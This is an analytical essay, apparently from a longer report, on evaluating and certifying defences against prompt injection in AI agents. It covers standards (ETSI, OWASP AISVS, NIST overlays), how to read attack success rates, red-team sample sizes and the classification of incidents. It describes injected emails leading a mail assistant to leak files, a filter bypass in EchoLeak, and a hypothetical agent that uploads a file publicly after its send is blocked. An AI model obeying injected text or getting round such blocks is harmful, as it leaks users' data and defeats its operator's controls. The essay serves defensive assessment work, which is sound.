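David C attributes the decline of SQL injection to better defaults and approaches that followed a decade of breaches. Defaults also account for the clearest gains in the other cases, including the block on macros and Android's move to safer languages. In their alert, CISA and the FBI ask manufacturers to check each proposed change to the code and to provide development libraries "that make the secure route the default one", so that developers get the safe version without having to remember a rule.

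Commercial pressure often works against such changes. An editor's note in SANS's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) blames persistent SQL injection on companies' preference for shipping products quickly. Google had an easier choice with Rust, which also made development more efficient. Vander Stoep found that Android's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Separating untrusted content from an agent's actions does not yet have this advantage, because developers have to write policies and users lose functions.

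Buyers can make security a commercial advantage by asking for it. The 2024 alert urged customers to ask suppliers whether they had reviewed their code for SQL injection. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) links MITRE's list to an initiative to improve what organisations demand from suppliers. The UK government has gone further by requiring Cyber Essentials for certain central government contracts since 2014. Card companies impose PCI DSS through contracts, and a shop that ignores it risks penalties. Commercial pressure can spread a standard's controls quickly, even if the standard specifies a filter where a redesign would have worked better.

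There is much less evidence that liability changed practice. After CISA circulated the 2025 list, someone asked on a mailing list for MITRE's weakness catalogue when releasing software with these weaknesses becomes negligence, noting that the industry had been publicising them for 16 years. The message was titled *Four of those 'continuing to appear' CWEs contributed to 36 CVEs*. In a case about SQL injection, a court could ask why the manufacturer had not used a parameterised query. In one about prompt injection, it would have to decide which incomplete set of precautions was reasonable, and standards are likely to influence that decision even where no law requires them.

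## Whether compliance can be tested

Courts judging a supplier's precautions and customers choosing between suppliers need evidence about the product. An assessor can look for evidence that the supplier follows a process, that a control is in place, or that attacks fail. A certificate could be based on any one of these, and a buyer who doesn't know which one may trust it too much.

| What the assessor checks | Typical requirements | Evidence | What a certificate tells a buyer |
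|---|---|---|---|
| A process exists | Model the threats, test before release, write an incident plan | Documents and interviews | Someone at the supplier considered the problem |
| A control is in place | Limit permissions, log actions, ask a person before high-impact actions | Settings, code and a trial run | The product has the safeguard, which may or may not stop an attack |
| Attacks fail | Withstand adversarial attacks | The results of attacking the product | How the product did against those attackers on that date |

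ETSI's duty to test every released system belongs in the first row rather than the last, because an assessor can confirm that the tests took place without checking their results. The employer in the earlier example met this duty even though its testers got injections through.

### One checkable requirement and one uncheckable one

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a catalogue of requirements for testers and auditors. Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can ask for the schedule, look up when the supplier last replaced the credentials, and answer yes or no.

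Provision 5.1.2-2 of the ETSI standard requires systems to "withstand" adversarial attacks. Two assessors could watch the same three injections out of a hundred succeed and disagree about whether the product conforms. To avoid this, they would have to agree before testing on who attacks, how many times, and how many successful attacks mean the product fails.

The requirement to replace credentials on a defined schedule is easier to check, but it does much less against prompt injection, because the mail-assistant theft finishes while the credential is still valid. A supplier could also meet the requirement by replacing its credentials once every ten years.

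Deterministic controls can avoid this trade-off. If the mail tool refuses any recipient who is not on a fixed list, an assessor who reads that code and tries some addresses learns something about every email an attacker could write, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. The assessor learns far less from confirming that a filter is in place if the filter's decision depends on the wording. A deterministic control's code still has to be checked for mistakes. EchoLeak, for example, got past Microsoft's link filter through a gap that a test of every notation for links would have found.

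### What assessors have to work with

ETSI's standard sets requirements but does not explain how to assess conformity with them. Another specification, TS 104 216, is meant to cover this, but techUK described it in January 2026 as still in development. Without a common method, a buyer comparing two suppliers that claim conformity cannot assume they passed the same tests.

AISVS is further along. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, covering areas including input validation, agents and logging. The requirements are sorted into three levels, from a baseline for every AI system to defences against sophisticated attackers. OWASP suggests at least Level 2 for most systems in production. OWASP's *序文*, the preface to a pre-release version, says assessors should be able to confirm each requirement objectively by testing, inspection or audit. A companion wiki suggests audit steps for each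 requirement and describes how mature the available tools are.

The standard is appealing because, as Beard writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a board can approve an AI policy and a procurement team can collect a supplier's assurances without anyone having checked the technology. He works for LRQA, which sells such checks, but he is right about the limits of paperwork. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, can confirm that an organisation's responsibilities and reviews are in order without anyone trying a prompt injection.

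However, meeting many AISVS requirements shows only that a control is in place. By Beard's account, one requires human approval of high-impact actions, and another requires software to screen tool outputs for indirect injections before the model reads them. An assessor who sees a screening program run can mark the second requirement as met, even if the program misses most injections with new wording. AISVS also includes no method for assessing risk, so a hospital cannot use it to determine how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

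In the United States, NIST is developing overlays, which select and adapt controls from its general catalogue for a particular kind of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term.) By 20 October 2026, the project had published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. The overlays for assistants and agents, where prompt injection matters most, had not reached that stage.

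The outline from NIST (2026) also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. A federal department may well have them, but a small company that adopted only the overlay would lack the controls that the overlay is meant to supplement.

Assessors can also test the right controls on the wrong unit. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, argued in comments to NIST that certifying components separately can approve a system whose components cause harm when they interact. The three CaMeL-protected agents that leaked data together are an example. The institute also warns about agents that share a model. If a thousand companies' assistants run on the same model, a malicious email that works on one may work on many of the others, so certifying each product separately does not show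 that their defences are independent.

In May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies told organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour until "security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". According to TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, this means that current methods cannot certify agents as safe. That claim is somewhat stronger than the agencies' wording, but it fits their doubts about validating agents.

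### What published attack rates count

Attacking the product gives the most direct evidence, but the result depends heavily on who attacks. NIST's AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, showed this in January 2025 when it tested how easily injections could hijack an agent. Attacks its testers developed for the test succeeded far more often than existing ones, and repeated attempts raised the success rate further. Those models are long out of date, but the same questions about the attacker and the number of attempts apply to results for current models.

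The table sets the 2026 results from earlier sections side by side.

| Model | Who reported the result | What the rate counts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, as a browser agent | Anthropic | Scenarios | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5, broader test | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Single automated attacks, all direct | About 0.05% |
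| Gemini 4 Argon, without external filters | Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios, with up to 320 adaptive queries each | 34 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, with external defences | Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios, with up to 25 queries each | 6 of 80 |

Someone who compared only the last column might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol resists injection 680 times better than Argon. But the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is the chance that a single attack works, while the one for Argon is the chance that at least one of several hundred works. If each attack on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 0.05% chance, 320 of them would succeed at least once in

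$$1-(1-0.0005)^{320} \approx 15\%$$

of scenarios. The gap shrinks from 680-fold to a little over twofold, before allowing for any other difference between the tests. The attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol were all direct, for example, while those on Argon only had to trigger a harmless tool call, which a model may be less inclined to refuse than an obvious crime.

In a test, an "attempt" may be a single query made while the attacker is still refining the text, whereas an employer would count only the emails that arrived.

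Gray Swan's 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts isn't enough to predict the rate after 100. If every scenario were equally hard and every attempt independent, each attempt would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and 100 attempts would succeed in about 13% of scenarios. If instead 2% of the scenarios were easy to break and the rest impossible, 100 attempts would still succeed in only 2%. A tester can help buyers distinguish these cases by publishing the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts.

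The Argon results include two such points. The attackers had broken 13 scenarios after 150 queries and 34 after 320. If the chance of success per query had been constant, they would have broken about 26 after 320. Luck may explain part of the difference in a test of this size, but attackers that learn from their failures would be expected to produce such a difference. For such attackers, calculations that treat attempts as independent are probably too optimistic.

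### How many failed attacks are enough

Suppose a tester attacks the mail assistant 300 times and every attack fails. The usual 95% upper bound on the true success rate, $p$, is the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1\%.$$

For large numbers of trials, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 failed attacks are still consistent with a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The employer's assistant could therefore resist all 300 test attacks and still be more likely than not to fall to a moderately persistent attacker.

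A buyer who wants more than that can calculate how long the test must be. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with $m$ independent attempts has at most a chance $r$ of succeeding, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{m \ln 0.05}{\ln (1-r)}$$

attacks without a single success. For 100 attempts and a 5% chance, $n$ is about 5,840. At ten minutes each, that would take a person about six months of full-time work. Software can do it much faster, but the result then covers only the kinds of attack that the software produces.

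That restriction matters more than the number of trials. The three weaker models that never succeeded against Argon made 15,000 queries each. If those queries had been independent, the formula would put their success rate below 0.02% per query. When Argon attacked itself with the same budget, the rate works out at about 0.09%. The extra trials made the estimate for weak attackers very precise but provided little information about a strong one. Similarly, 300 emails built from one template are closer to one trial than to 300.

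Small tests let poor products through, though they are sensible on a small budget. If one attack in ten works on a product, there is a 28% chance that a dozen attacks will all fail. A supplier allowed three attempts at this test has about a 63% chance of passing at least once. A standard that relied on such results would have to fix the number of attacks in advance and require suppliers to disclose every failed test.

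The employer needs far fewer test attacks when an assessor can verify a deterministic control. If ordinary code stops the assistant from sending files outside the company, the tester can concentrate on breaking that code and on the harms it doesn't cover, such as a false claim in the summary.

### When a test result expires

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and filters that was tested. Many employers rent the model from another company, which can replace it without changing the employer's software. The new version may be better overall, as Opus 5 was in Gray Swan's test. But some attacks that used to fail may work on the new version even if the average result improves, and a supplier that relies on the old result would not know about them.

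Attackers can also get better tools after a product has been tested. Nobody outside Google could have used Gemini 4 Argon to attack an assistant before the model was released, so any certificate issued before then is based on tests with weaker automated attackers. An assessor who repeats last year's attacks on an unchanged product will get much the same result and won't learn whether it resists the newer attackers.

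Beard notes that yearly checks already struggle to keep up with software that changes continuously. It would be more practical to run a fixed set of attacks automatically at every update and bring in adaptive attackers when a new model or tool is added. The fixed set can catch an update that weakens the product's defenses, but it cannot show that the product is safe from new attacks.

A certificate should also identify what it covers. OWASP advises citing the version with any AISVS requirement, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because the numbering may change. A product certificate could similarly list the model version, tools and permissions, the attackers and their budget, the number of successful attacks, and the date. If the supplier replaces the model, the measured attack rate no longer applies, but a verified recipient list remains valid until someone changes its code.

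### How incident reports count injections

Records of real incidents could show whether certified products suffer fewer attacks, if organisations counted injections consistently. New US guidance makes consistent counting less likely. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. The guidance's central term is "SI control incident", which means that an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls or human oversight.

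An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices therefore treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If the mail assistant leaks a file because of instructions in a stranger's email, the leak is not a control incident, but the same leak could be one if no attacker was involved.

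Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. Excluding injection is sensible, though, because US law already defines a cybersecurity incident as one in which a system or its information is the target, while the new term covers cases where the AI system is the source of the problem. The injected mail assistant would normally fall under the older definition, so legal duties to report still apply. Under the practices, organisations should also notify third parties whose systems an agent has compromised. The drawback is less informative statistics, because a general cybersecurity report may not distinguish an injection from a stolen password.

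The guidance also has a small audience. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance concerns highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones "with reduced safeguards". An employer with a mail assistant can use some of its practices, but few such employers will report anything under it. A law firm writing in National Law Review nevertheless expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

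Applying the exclusion during an incident may be hard. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The article argues that investigators usually start with an account, its permissions and a list of actions, and do not yet know why the agent acted. It adds that in four weeks, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request. An investigator may have to find which of a request's commands came from text on a web page, and cannot classify the incident if the logs do not include that text.

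Some cases may fit neither category well. Suppose an injected email tells the assistant to send out a file, the mail tool blocks it, and the assistant uploads the file to a public folder instead. The attacker asked for the theft, but the assistant chose how to get around the block.

Participants at NIST's own workshop on AI incidents, held in May 2026 with more than 400 people, identified similar problems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection, and that varying outputs make an incident hard to reproduce. Poor reproducibility affects one of the most useful October practices, replaying an incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. If an injection works one time in five, the attack will probably fail in a single replay even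 if nothing has been fixed. The operator should first repeat the attack on the old system enough times to establish a success rate for comparison.

Companies also have no shared definition of an AI incident, according to Craig Porter of the research firm Gartner, quoted in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. He predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal policy violations or misguided AI behaviour, and the rest from malicious attacks. That prediction would be difficult to check without an agreed way to recognise an injection.

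NIST may yet improve this. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to revise its main incident-response guide. NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Prompt injection would presumably go in the first part, although the resulting harm may look like a malfunction when staff first report it. NIST could avoid missing these cases by having reports under both parts record whether untrusted content influenced the AI agent's action, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.
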